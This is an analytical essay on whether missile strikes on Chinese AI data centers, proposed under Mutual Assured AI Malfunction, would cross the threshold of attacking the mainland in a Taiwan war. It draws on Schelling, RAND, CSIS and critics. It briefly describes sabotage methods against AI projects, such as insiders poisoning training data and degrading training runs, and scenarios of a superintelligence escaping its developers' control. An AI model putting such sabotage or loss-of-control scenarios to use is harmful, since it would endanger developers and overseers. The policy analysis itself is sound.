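# Kinetic strikes on AI facilities and the threshold of attacking the Chinese mainland in a Taiwan conflict

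## The two escalation ladders and where they meet

A kinetic strike on an AI facility is an attack with missiles, bombs or drones on a data center that trains or runs advanced artificial intelligence, or on its power supply. Since 2025, some American strategists have argued that great powers will refrain from pursuing dominant AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the project, with physical attack as a last resort. This idea is called AI-sabotage deterrence here, and its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

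A separate debate is about whether US forces defending Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, should also strike targets on the Chinese mainland. Doing so would cross the mainland-strike threshold by expanding the war beyond Taiwan and its surroundings. Defense analysts treat this as a major escalation in its own right.

Few writers have considered the two subjects together, although China is also the obvious rival in the AI debate. Analysts therefore largely have to infer whether a strike on a Chinese AI facility would cross the mainland-strike threshold, blur it or be treated as separate from it, and how China would probably respond.

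### Ladders, thresholds and sanctuary

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by how serious they are. The American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn popularized the idea in 1965 with a ladder of 44 rungs that ran from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. A ladder suggests a single scale, but wars can get worse in several ways at once. *Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US Army by the research institute RAND, distinguishes a spread to new territory, a widening of aims, a rise in violence (which includes a change in the kind of target) and a move to more advanced or destructive weapons. An act can rank low on one of these scales and high on another.

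The RAND team counts an increase in fighting as escalation only if at least one party believes it has become a different kind of conflict, and defines a threshold as a line that at least one party considers significant. The attacker therefore does not decide alone where the thresholds are. A government may cross one without knowing that its enemy had drawn it, which strategists call inadvertent escalation. The team settled on fifteen questions to ask about any proposed act, including whether it goes beyond a response in kind, whether it threatens especially sensitive targets and whether the rival could mistake it for the start of a wider offensive. They refused to reduce the answers to one number.

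The classic account of why some limits in war hold comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so they mostly have to find limits by tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct which limits it will respect and guesses which ones the other will. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asked people where two parachutists who land in unfamiliar country with the same map should go to find each other if they can't communicate. On one version of the map, seven of eight respondents chose the bridge. Asked where they would go to meet someone in New York with no place agreed, more than half chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called his sample unscientific, but it does show how people can agree without communicating, by picking something conspicuous that has no close competitor.

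From this he concluded that a tacit limit in war must differ from its alternatives in kind, because a difference of degree gives the two sides nothing to converge on. His example is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could understand a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, while "some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom, each with many similar answers. He cautioned that the argument helps in looking for limits that enemies might observe, but doesn't give the probability that they will.

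Geography supplies some of the best limits in war, and Schelling used the strait between Taiwan and the mainland as an example. Because an island is a single unit and water is a conspicuous boundary, the Communist and Nationalist armies could settle on a line there that would have been unstable anywhere on land. An attack across the water would signal that the tacit agreement was over. Schelling had two Chinese armies in mind rather than an American air campaign, but the same shoreline marks the threshold for strikes on the mainland, and by his test it is about as good a marker as a war could have.

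A sanctuary is territory that a belligerent could strike but leaves alone. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* gives the standard example, the Korean War, in passages extracted at length in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, even when Chinese armies were fighting south of it. The other side did not attack the American bases in Japan, bomb the vital port area of Pusan or, except with shore batteries, attack American ships. Each side could have ended the other's sanctuary. By the 1960s, according to Schelling, "limited war" usually meant a war in which the homelands of the two main adversaries, the United States and the Soviet Union, stayed untouched.

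People also expect a country to defend its homeland more readily than other territory. *Arms and Influence* observes that nobody supposed Churchill had redone his calculations before he promised that the British would fight on the beaches, whereas going to war over Poland was a different kind of decision. A country needs little effort to convince others that it will respond to an attack on its own soil.

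The same book leaves some room for limited attacks on a homeland. The extracts in Isegoria include an imagined war in Iran in which Soviet aircraft fly from bases north of the Caucasus and American forces hit those bases. The scenario involved small nuclear warheads, and Schelling called it risky, but he thought the Soviet government might read the attack as only an extension of the local war if the intent was visible. The victim would have to be able to see from the pattern of the attack where it was going to stop.

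### Taiwan and the mainland

China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and has not renounced the use of force to take it. The United States has no treaty that obliges it to fight for the island, but it arms Taiwan, keeps forces in Japan and on Guam, and has long left open whether it would intervene. If it did, American and Chinese forces would fight each other directly. *The First Battle of the Next War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes 24 runs of a war game in which US, Taiwanese and Japanese forces face a Chinese landing. China has also rehearsed blockades of the island repeatedly since 2022, and CSIS's *Lights Out?* warns that a blockade could grow into a large-scale war.

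An invading army has to cross a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and must then be supplied across it. According to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*, a newsletter's summary of the invasion games, the defenders' success depended on destroying the amphibious fleet and any ports and airports that Chinese troops had captured on Taiwan. The fleet is in mainland harbors before and after the crossing, and the aircraft and missiles that cover it start from mainland airfields and launch sites. Apart from what has already landed on Taiwan, then, nearly everything an American commander would want to hit is either at sea or on Chinese soil. A commander who respects the mainland sanctuary can attack the ships at sea but not in their harbors.

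In at least one wargame, reported by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), the team playing China responded to attacks on the mainland by using a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam. However, in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when a Chinese invasion was close to failing.

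### The MAIM ladder

The ladder for attacks on AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper is about the dangers of superintelligence, which *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an IAPS review of the debate, defines as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. A state that built one might dominate every other state, or might lose control of the system. The paper argues that because either outcome would threaten rivals' survival, they will disable the project first, and a state that expects this will hesitate to start. It calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It calls the acts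 of sabotage "maiming attacks" and arranges them as follows.

| Rung | Acts at this level | Line an attacker crosses to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | None |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI); secretly spoiling training runs; making chips fail more often | Covert sabotage threshold |
| Overt cyberattack | Cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants; deleting code | Overt sabotage threshold |
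| Kinetic attack | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants | Kinetic threshold |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attack on many data centers; threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI | Escalation to broader hostilities |

Espionage is the first step on the ladder because a saboteur has to know what to aim at. *Superintelligence Strategy* considers this step easy and says that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough at most AI companies. The next step is covert sabotage. A blackmailed insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Covert sabotage is particularly suited to AI because developers cannot predict well how even an undisturbed training run will turn out, so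 they may not notice the interference.

In an overt cyberattack, the attacker gives up that cover and targets the chips' cooling or a nearby power plant, accepting that the victim will notice. The authors expect some leaders to contemplate kinetic attacks only if these steps fall short, on the grounds that letting one actor dominate or destroy the world is the greater danger. But they call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". They want states to expand their cyberattack capabilities so that nobody has to resort to missiles. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular statement of the proposal, also calls for this expansion.

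The strength of the remark depends on cyberattacks remaining effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper critical of both racing and MAIM, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone.

By Schelling's test, the lines between secret and open attacks and between software and explosives are strong because they mark differences in kind, and a victim can tell a bombing from a cyberattack. The line between the top two rungs looks weaker, because an attack on one data center differs from an attack on many only in number. It is unclear whether a strike on two sites would still count as limited, or a strike on five if the project spreads its training over five. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses a version of this problem by urging the AI powers to clarify the ladder in advance and make each side's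 readiness to maim common knowledge. This amounts to Schelling's condition of mutual recognition, but three Americans cannot meet it by publishing a ladder, because Chinese leaders would have to recognize the same rungs.

### What a missile would hit

From the outside, an AI facility looks like a large industrial plant. Long halls hold racks of specialized chips, wired together so that many thousands can work on one training run. Pumps and chillers remove the heat. A substation supplies electricity, and some sites have their own gas turbines or draw on a nearby power plant.

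Engineers measure the size of such a site by the power it can draw. By 2026 the largest could draw on the order of 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Colossus 2, an American site owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, is among the biggest. It gives an idea of how big a target a leading AI project can present, though its size doesn't indicate how much power any particular Chinese site draws.

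Data centers of this size are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect satellites to spot a national superintelligence project easily, and they write that data centers above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would also be harder, and insiders and hackers would still be a threat. They propose building large data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities.

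The choice between striking the data halls and striking their power supply matters, although the ladder puts both on one rung. Destroyed chips are gone until the owner can replace them. Damage to a substation or power plant stops the computing until it is repaired, and if the facility also feeds the public grid, people who have nothing to do with AI lose power too. The halls may also have mixed uses, which an attacker cannot determine from the outside of the building. The authors worry about attacks on data centers that only run consumer services, and recommend inspections so that a rival can tell these from a destabilizing project.

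In the 1960s, Schelling considered a hypothetical war to coerce China and thought the United States should prefer targets of high value to the regime and industrial plants with few people in or near them, according to extracts in Isegoria. A remote data center would fit that description fairly well. He assumed the campaign would use low-yield nuclear weapons, which suggests he had a very serious war in mind.

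### Where the ladders meet

The MAIM rungs differ mainly in the means of attack, while the mainland-strike threshold depends on where the attack lands. A cyberattack on the cooling system of a data center in northern China is not a mainland strike, because no missile or bomb lands there. At the next rung the attack is physical, so it matters whether the target is on the mainland.

A missile strike on a data center in mainland China would hit territory that the Taiwan debate treats as a sanctuary. That alone makes it doubtful that a state could bomb the data center without starting up the escalation ladders that already exist with China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to assume it could, since they place climbing "existing escalation ladders" among the broader hostilities, one rung above a kinetic attack on a data center.

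Schelling also wrote that retaliating outside the place of the provocation makes it harder for both sides to find new limits, because the victim cannot tell what the retaliator now considers out of bounds. The location of a strike may therefore not settle how China interprets it. If the provocation is the AI project itself, a strike on the project stays at the place of the provocation, and China might be able to recognize its limit. If the two countries are already fighting around Taiwan, the same strike extends the war hundreds of kilometers inland to a plant that is not used to transport troops. When aimed at China, the fourth rung of the MAIM ladder is also a strike on the mainland, and it is unclear whether leaders in Beijing would judge it by its target or its location.

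## Whether the United States should strike the Chinese mainland at all

If Chinese leaders judged a strike on a data center by its location, it would carry all the risks that American defense analysts see in bombing China. Those analysts have debated mainland strikes since about 2010, mostly strikes on airfields, ports and missile launchers. Some would rule them out, or limit them to a small area and a short list of targets. Others think US forces could lose a war over Taiwan, or take far longer to win it, if they had to leave Chinese bases alone. The debate has hardly touched on AI, and most of the reasons it offers for striking the mainland don't apply to a data center.

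### AirSea Battle and the cost of a sanctuary

In 2010 Jan van Tol and three co-authors at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute, proposed a way of fighting China that they called AirSea Battle. Many analysts had believed that US forces could defeat Chinese aggression without striking the mainland. Meyers (2015) explains in *The Real Problem with Strikes on Mainland China* that some strategists had come to expect a harder fight, in which US forces would have to destroy the missile launchers, radars and command centers used in the Chinese attacks.

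American aircraft near Taiwan would depend on a small number of bases in Japan and on Guam, which China can hit with missiles from its own territory. If the launchers are off limits, US forces would have to shoot down the missiles one at a time or absorb the damage. Destroying a launcher, or the radar that finds targets for it, prevents many attacks. According to Military Strategy Magazine, advocates of AirSea Battle therefore believe that any American effort would flounder without mainland strikes, especially early in a war.

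Mark Gunzinger, a former bomber pilot and one of van Tol's co-authors, also argues from reciprocity. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, he objects that people who call attacks on Chinese bases highly escalatory often assume that China will attack American bases in Japan and on Guam, which is US territory. He suggests telling Beijing that the United States may respond to such attacks by striking the mainland. He says that leaving those strikes out of US war plans would give China an "operational sanctuary".

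Gunzinger's proposed rule has some of the clarity that Schelling looked for in a limit, because both sides can see whether missiles have hit a base. But the rule is about bases, and the targets he names are bomber and fighter airfields and the logistics of China's rocket forces, all of which would be used in the fighting.

Some of the pressure to strike the mainland comes from the mix of weapons the United States has. *Denial Without Disaster* (Cochran, Kim and colleagues, 2024), part of a four-volume RAND study for the Air Force, found that a lack of long-range munitions suited to attacking Chinese ships pushes the United States toward targets on land. A missile designed for fixed targets can hit a pier or a fuel depot but may be useless against a moving ship. Buying more anti-ship missiles would weaken this reason for striking the mainland.

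According to Meyers, those who expect a president to approve strikes on the mainland also tend to assume that the strikes would stay within a limited area, such as the Nanjing military region, the Chinese command that faced Taiwan at the time. That is a much narrower campaign than one against valuable targets anywhere in China.

### Offshore Control and the case for restraint

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American military leaders planned surprise air strikes on Cuba, but President Kennedy rejected them as too dangerous. In *Reconsidering Attacks on Mainland China*, MacLean (2021), a US Air Force officer, thinks civilian leaders could likewise reject strikes on China in a crisis over Taiwan. He wants the armed forces to have workable alternatives in addition to the ability to strike China. Forces take decades to design, train and equip, so the military couldn't improvise those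 alternatives after a president had rejected strikes.

T. X. Hammes of the National Defense University proposed the best-known alternative, Offshore Control, a distant blockade that would cut off China's imports of critical resources and stop the exports its economy depends on. He argued that AirSea Battle would cost too much, could set off a nuclear war by accident and would be less effective than his blockade. Another option, maritime denial, would use ships, submarines, aircraft and missiles to keep China from using the sea around Taiwan, especially for a landing. Grossman and Meyers (2019) say the American debate has settled on three strategies: mainland strikes, distant blockade and maritime denial.

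In *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*, Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) expect a blockade to need many months or years to take full effect, whereas China might take Taiwan in months or even weeks if US forces didn't fight the invasion directly. They also doubt that a blockade would be safe, even though it would spare the mainland from attack, because Chinese leaders might escalate sharply to break it if it damaged the economy badly enough to threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Maritime denial acts faster, but the defenders would have to sink the invasion fleet while Chinese launchers kept firing at them. MacLean points out that both alternatives would probably require stronger Taiwanese defenses.

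The main argument for accepting these costs is the risk of nuclear war. In *Is the U.S. Ready for War With China?*, the defense analyst Franz-Stefan Gady describes how one could start even if the American campaign went well. In his scenario, US forces use more than 33,000 precision weapons against over 8,500 locations in the opening strikes, while cyberattacks cripple China's military networks. Chinese leaders see their forces failing and can no longer communicate properly with those that remain. In a panic, they might fire a nuclear weapon over open water to make the Americans stop, and it is unclear whether Washington would take that as a reason to attack China's remaining nuclear forces. The scenario is hypothetical and there is no evidence about how likely it is, but it identifies a problem with attacking command systems, since strikes that disorganize an army can also deprive its leaders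 of the information they need to stay calm.

In *Why a Taiwan conflict could go nuclear*, a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, Sweeney (2021) puts more weight on what China's leaders stand to lose. He argues that Beijing regards Taiwan as a domestic matter and that a failed invasion could be a question of life and death for the leaders who ordered it. They might then turn to nuclear weapons without having planned to. He also warns that US forces could hit nuclear missiles by accident because China mixes them with conventional ones, a form of entanglement.

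An earlier RAND study, published in 2016 and quoted by MacLean, listed conditions under which Chinese leaders might consider using nuclear weapons in a long and severe war. Chinese forces might be close to total destruction, or the state close to collapse. American attacks might have left the homeland defenseless and spread beyond military targets, perhaps to the political leadership. Or US conventional strikes might hit, or appear to hit, parts of China's nuclear deterrent, such as long-range missiles and strategic command systems. The RAND team still considered nuclear use unlikely, and thought the United States could make it less likely by being careful about how extensively it attacked the Chinese homeland.

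The disagreement about the odds of nuclear escalation is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific, put them "somewhere between nil and zero", even with attacks on the mainland, because he trusted planners to tell nuclear forces from non-nuclear ones. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge replied that the danger was of high consequence rather than high probability. MacLean, who recounts the exchange, notes that both consider nuclear use unlikely in absolute terms and expect the danger to grow as China comes closer to losing. They differ mostly on how much a small chance of nuclear war should count against a better chance of saving Taiwan.

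China's nuclear forces have grown since Sweeney wrote, when the Pentagon put the country's operational warheads in the low 200s. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, RAND's *Denial Without Disaster* concluded that the United States must now treat China as if it had a secure second-strike capability, meaning that it could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. A nuclear war would therefore do more damage to the United States, which is a reason for restraint. But China would also have less reason to fire its missiles early if it were confident they would survive. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger during a bombing campaign.

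Restraint could also weaken deterrence before a war. Schelling argued in the 1960s that a state can show commitment by giving up its own ability to back down, so that only the adversary can still avoid a clash. By this logic, preparing a milder option suggests to Beijing that Washington would rather not use the harsher one. MacLean replies that this works only if China believes the threat. If Chinese leaders doubt that a president would bomb the mainland, and the United States has no other way to stop an invasion, they may conclude that Washington would do very little. He therefore wants the United States to have both milder and harsher options. Meyers, who is more skeptical of mainland strikes, considers the claim that they deter better speculative.

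### What a president would approve

Meyers wrote in 2015 that "the president will balk," citing mainly the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958. Chinese artillery bombarded Quemoy, an island a few miles off the mainland held by nearly 100,000 Nationalist soldiers. US military leaders proposed low-yield nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields to prevent an invasion. President Eisenhower was reluctant, partly because the Soviet Union, then China's ally, might have retaliated against Taiwan. China never invaded, so he didn't have to choose between the strikes and defeat.

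Meyers admits the comparison's obvious weakness, which is that Eisenhower was considering nuclear weapons and AirSea Battle uses conventional ones. He answers that Eisenhower's national security strategy treated small nuclear weapons much like very large ordinary bombs. This answers the objection only in part, because Eisenhower would have had less reason to hesitate if he had fully believed it. The episode is therefore better evidence about nuclear strikes than about conventional ones. The wider historical record also shows leaders hesitating. Cochran and colleagues conclude from it that political leaders might not authorize strikes on the mainland, since they were already hesitant before China had nuclear weapons.

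Meyers later studied the question more systematically in a doctoral dissertation, RAND's *Mainland Strikes and U.S. Military Strategy Towards China* (2019). He used presidential archives to compare the bombing campaigns of the Korean and Vietnam wars with a hypothetical war against China. He interviewed twenty members of the American national security elite about how they would decide whether to strike. He also ran an online survey experiment in which 85 members of that elite considered a Taiwan scenario, varying its details to see which ones changed their answers.

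Meyers concluded, less categorically than in his 2015 article, that mainland strikes are possible but not guaranteed. China's nuclear weapons appeared to make strikes less likely without ruling them out. According to RAND, a Chinese attack on American forces made them dramatically more likely, and limiting the targets also increased the probability. Support varied with respondents' characteristics, including their age, party, and views on Taiwan and Chinese nuclear weapons. Meyers advised planners to prepare for war both with and without mainland strikes, and to be explicit about the trade-offs between the forces each would need.

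A sample of 85 is respectable for a survey of officials and experts, who are hard to recruit, but it is too small to detect small differences reliably. If half of them saw one version of a scenario and half saw another, support would have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The large effect of a Chinese attack on US forces is therefore easier to trust than smaller differences, such as those between age groups. Respondents also answered the questionnaire without facing casualties or threats from an adversary. A president who had just lost an aircraft carrier might be more willing to strike than the survey suggests, or much more afraid of the consequences.

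The survey's implications for a strike on an AI facility are mixed. A single data center is about as limited as a target set can be, which might favor support. But in the main MAIM scenario, the United States would strike to stop a dangerous AI project, and there might be no prior attack on US forces, the event that did most to raise support for mainland strikes. A war over Taiwan could include such an attack, although respondents who wanted to respond to one were not necessarily thinking of AI facilities as targets.

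### Choosing targets on the mainland

The United States could hit most potential targets on the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons in service or planned by 2030, according to Cochran and colleagues. One of the missiles they examine has a range of 1,000 kilometers, and a longer-range version has a range of 1,800. Launched from aircraft 400 kilometers off the coast, they would reach roughly 600 and 1,400 kilometers inland. The limits on striking these targets are mainly political.

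The RAND team calls mainland targeting a "critical, but not binary" threshold for American officials. A president might give commanders strike authority, which is permission to hit a given class of targets, only for embarkation ports. But the classes overlap. A command post may direct both an invasion and the defense of the capital, and an airfield may serve several purposes. The team sees a distinct possibility that China would misread a strike's purpose and take it as more escalatory than the United States intended.

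They recommend keeping the weapons but using them with care. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they accept that the United States might have to fight at a slower pace, hit less ideal targets and operate from farther away than commanders would like. They also want the Air Force to protect its long-range strike forces well enough that a limited Chinese nuclear attack on them isn't tempting, and to set up a center that trains personnel to weigh escalation when they choose targets. These measures reduce military effectiveness, and the United States might have to forgo some of the targets that would help most in battle.

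Heim and colleagues offer a more general way to choose targets, based on how a strike is supposed to end the war. In a strategy of denial, US forces destroy what China needs to seize Taiwan, such as the ships and aircraft that carry and supply its troops, until Beijing concludes that it can't take the island by fighting on. In a strategy of military cost imposition, they damage other things China values, such as its trade or war-supporting industry, until Beijing decides that the war isn't worth the damage. Heim and colleagues prefer denial and would keep cost imposition as a last resort.

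Their main objection to cost imposition is the "Goldilocks challenge". A target has to be valuable enough that China would give up its campaign for Taiwan to protect it, but not so valuable that China would escalate dangerously to stop the attacks. Because Beijing cares so much about Taiwan, there may be no such target. American officials ran into this problem in 1980, when they considered how to keep the Soviet Union from seizing Iran. The military's Joint Staff doubted that it could defeat an invasion, so it proposed hitting Soviet targets elsewhere. When asked to specify the targets, it could find none that would hurt the Soviets enough without risking a worldwide war.

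Cost imposition also has to work fast enough to save Taiwan, and the faster methods tend to be more dangerous. China would also have to believe that the attacks would stop if it gave in. Heim and colleagues doubt that Chinese leaders would believe this, because those leaders already distrust American motives and could see attacks on critical infrastructure as an attempt to bring down the regime.

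A strategy of denial avoids some of these problems, but its advocates could still disagree about whether to strike the mainland. Some might favor hitting troop ships in port because the ships are part of the invasion, while others might wait until they sail. Both groups would need to show that the target contributes to the attack on Taiwan.

### Official policy

President Biden said repeatedly that US forces would defend Taiwan, but he did not make this a formal commitment. The long-standing ambiguity about whether the United States would intervene also leaves open which targets it would strike. The Pentagon's January 2026 National Defense Strategy makes denial the aim, with a strong defense along the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. That aim is compatible with both Heim and colleagues' advice and a campaign against Chinese ports and airfields.

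Specialists don't seem to agree on how escalation would help. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for which participants completed 106 runs of a game about simultaneous crises in Europe, Korea and Taiwan. Playing the United States, they escalated at the first decision in half of the runs, generally by conventional means. Across the game, American escalation sometimes achieved its purpose and sometimes failed disastrously, and no course of action did consistently better than the others.

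The organizers conclude that American thinking relies heavily on escalation without explaining clearly how to manage it or how adversaries would respond. They also report that the opposing side tended to read limited American escalation as weakness, which should worry advocates of restraint. The game was not designed to test mainland strikes, so it provides only indirect evidence for this dispute.

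### A data center as a target

A data center that trains AI models usually wouldn't meet the tests that most advocates of mainland strikes apply, though an airfield used by bombers that attack Taiwan would. Destroying the data center would not stop a landing craft or ground an aircraft, and the model being trained there might not have been ready until long after the battle. A president's approval is also more plausible if strikes are limited to a certain area, and a site deep inland would fall outside that kind of limit.

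If the Chinese military uses a data center during the war to pick missile targets or plan the supply of an invasion force, the facility serves as a command center, and a planner could defend a strike on it as denial. However, the strike would carry the danger that Gady describes, since it would degrade the systems Chinese leaders use to follow the war. A stronger military justification would make it harder to present the strike as separate from an attack on Chinese command. American intelligence would also need to know what the computers were being used for.

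If the United States instead bombed the facility to make China abandon the invasion, the strike would be cost imposition, and the Goldilocks challenge would apply in full. If Chinese leaders see the data center as an expensive industrial plant, losing it is unlikely to outweigh Taiwan. If they see it as the source of future dominance, as MAIM assumes leaders of great powers will, they may take large risks to retaliate and protect what is left.

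*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its case for striking AI facilities on the threat from the AI project itself, which is unrelated to Taiwan. Acting on that reason in a Taiwan war would add a second war aim, and Heim and colleagues advise keeping war aims narrow so that China can tolerate defeat. China could end a war of denial by calling off the invasion, but the reason for bombing its data centers would remain. Beijing would therefore have little assurance that the bombing would end unless it also gave up the AI project and the United States could verify that it had.

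Gunzinger's argument from reciprocity also does little to justify striking data centers. If Chinese missiles hit an American airfield, reciprocity would support striking Chinese airfields. Under the same rule, the United States could strike Chinese data centers only after China attacked an American one, and a government trying to prevent a rival from reaching superintelligence could not wait for that. If the United States struck first, the rule would support Chinese strikes on American data centers.

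Striking a single data center, though, may carry less nuclear risk than striking the targets that AirSea Battle requires. Destroying it would not leave China's airspace undefended or bring its army close to collapse, and it would not threaten the nuclear deterrent unless the data center supported nuclear command. A long campaign against radars, missile launchers and command posts could do all three. The risk would depend heavily on how US forces reached the site. Missiles launched from outside Chinese airspace might hit it without any other attack on the mainland, but if bombers had to fly inland, commanders would probably want to destroy the air defenses along the route first.

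## Whether physical attacks on AI projects could stay limited

A missile attack on one data center would be far smaller than the air campaigns that advocates of AirSea Battle have in mind, but the attacker would not control how the other side responded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that rival powers could keep such an attack from growing into a wider war. Most of the specialists who have responded to them doubt it.

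Several of these writers mainly discuss a Chinese attack on American data centers, because they expect the United States to lead in AI. Oscar Delaney, who reviewed the arguments for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says similar dynamics could apply with the roles reversed. That seems right for most of the arguments, but the two countries have different weapons and nuclear policies, so some objections are stronger for one attacker than the other.

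### The case for a limited strike

The argument starts from what a state would lose by doing nothing. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think a rival would most plausibly become dominant through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research that produces the next generation of AI. Once that began, a state only months behind might never catch up, and the leader might find a way to neutralize that state's nuclear forces.

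Rivals would have little reason to trust assurances, since a state that had become unbeatable could break them. A government that expects subjugation or destruction has little to lose by attacking, so "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, considers the threat credible. The threat also avoids a weakness of nuclear deterrence. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack can't undo the damage by retaliating, so its enemy may doubt that it would. Bombing a data center would remove at least part of the danger, so the attacker would have a practical reason to carry out the threat.

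The attack also looks feasible, because large data centers are hard to hide or protect. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a developer who stopped to protect everything would fall behind.

None of this keeps an attack limited, so MAIM includes proposals to make attacks less destructive and easier to interpret. Putting AI facilities in remote areas would reduce the number of people an attack killed. Delaney adds that the sites should be separate from critical military and civilian infrastructure. A government that had lost chips and buildings but few lives would face less public pressure to retaliate and have less reason to think the attacker was targeting its army or cities.

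If states agreed on the steps of escalation in advance, the victim would have a chance to back down. A state that found its training runs spoiled, and then suffered an open cyberattack on its cooling systems, would know what the dispute was about before any missile arrived. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the attacker to convey growing alarm with each step. In their view, a rival that responded only by protecting its project would confirm that it had belligerent intentions.

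Inspections, or technical checks on the chips, would reduce the risk of attacking the wrong building.

In China, however, most remote land is in the interior, so an American strike on a remote site chosen to save lives would usually have to go deeper into the mainland.

### Whether the threat is credible against a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. Even if it would, they don't think a state could credibly threaten an attack to prevent it, mainly because the victim can deter the attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they expect a missile attack on a data center to be even more dangerous for China. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could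 also promise massive retaliation in advance, protect its data centers and make its progress hard to judge from outside.

China could do much the same. It couldn't openly threaten a nuclear response to a conventional strike without abandoning its no-first-use policy, but American planners can't be certain that China would keep to that policy after an attack on the mainland.

RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats a more practical objection that he first made with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This seems too strong for an American attack on China, given the reach of US conventional weapons that Cochran and colleagues describe and the thousands of targets in Gady's scenario. The objection is more convincing for a Chinese attack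 on the continental United States, which is beyond the range of most of China's conventional missiles. If only one side can carry out kinetic strikes without nuclear weapons, that step on the escalation ladder isn't really mutual.

The number of targets also affects whether an attack could stay limited. A campaign against hundreds of sites would hardly look limited. An attack on one or two would be easier to carry out and to recognize as limited, but it could work only if the project depended on those sites. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that this dependence will weaken as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many locations, and that frontier progress may eventually not require large data centers.

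In his IAPS review, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect that, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks. If both were true, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The probability of all three is about 25 percent.

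These are one analyst's judgments, and the 25 percent is not the probability of a missile strike. Delaney's list of possible attacks begins with hacking, followed by hiring local criminals to cut cables or blow up data centers, assassinating researchers, and firing conventional missiles. It ends with nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across the continent. He thinks China would be much less likely to use the methods toward the end of the list.

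An attack by hired criminals with explosives is hard to place on the MAIM ladder because it would cause physical damage without US forces attacking the mainland. The criminals could destroy part of a data center, and the victim might be unable to prove who had paid them. A government that wanted to destroy a Chinese data center but feared the consequences of a missile strike would probably consider hiring criminals first.

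### Whether the trigger is visible

Even a believable threat needs a trigger that both sides can recognize. In nuclear deterrence, the trigger is a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney argue that progress toward superintelligence includes no comparable event, so a country can use what strategists call salami slicing, advancing in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

Hendrycks proposes recursion as the line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would leave almost no margin for error. A country might need very little time to get from acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software, to a weapon that disables its rival's nuclear arsenal. Abilities useful for AI research also improve as a by-product of general progress. A foreign government would have to judge a project's abilities from a distance, when even its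 developers can't predict how good their next model will be and can improve a finished one with further training and software tools.

Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. *Superintelligence Strategy* says the threat of attack would make a rival accept inspections, but the threat depends on a trigger that nobody can monitor until inspectors are let in. To avoid this problem, he says, a state would have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and attacking those would no longer be limited to the AI project.

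Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid.

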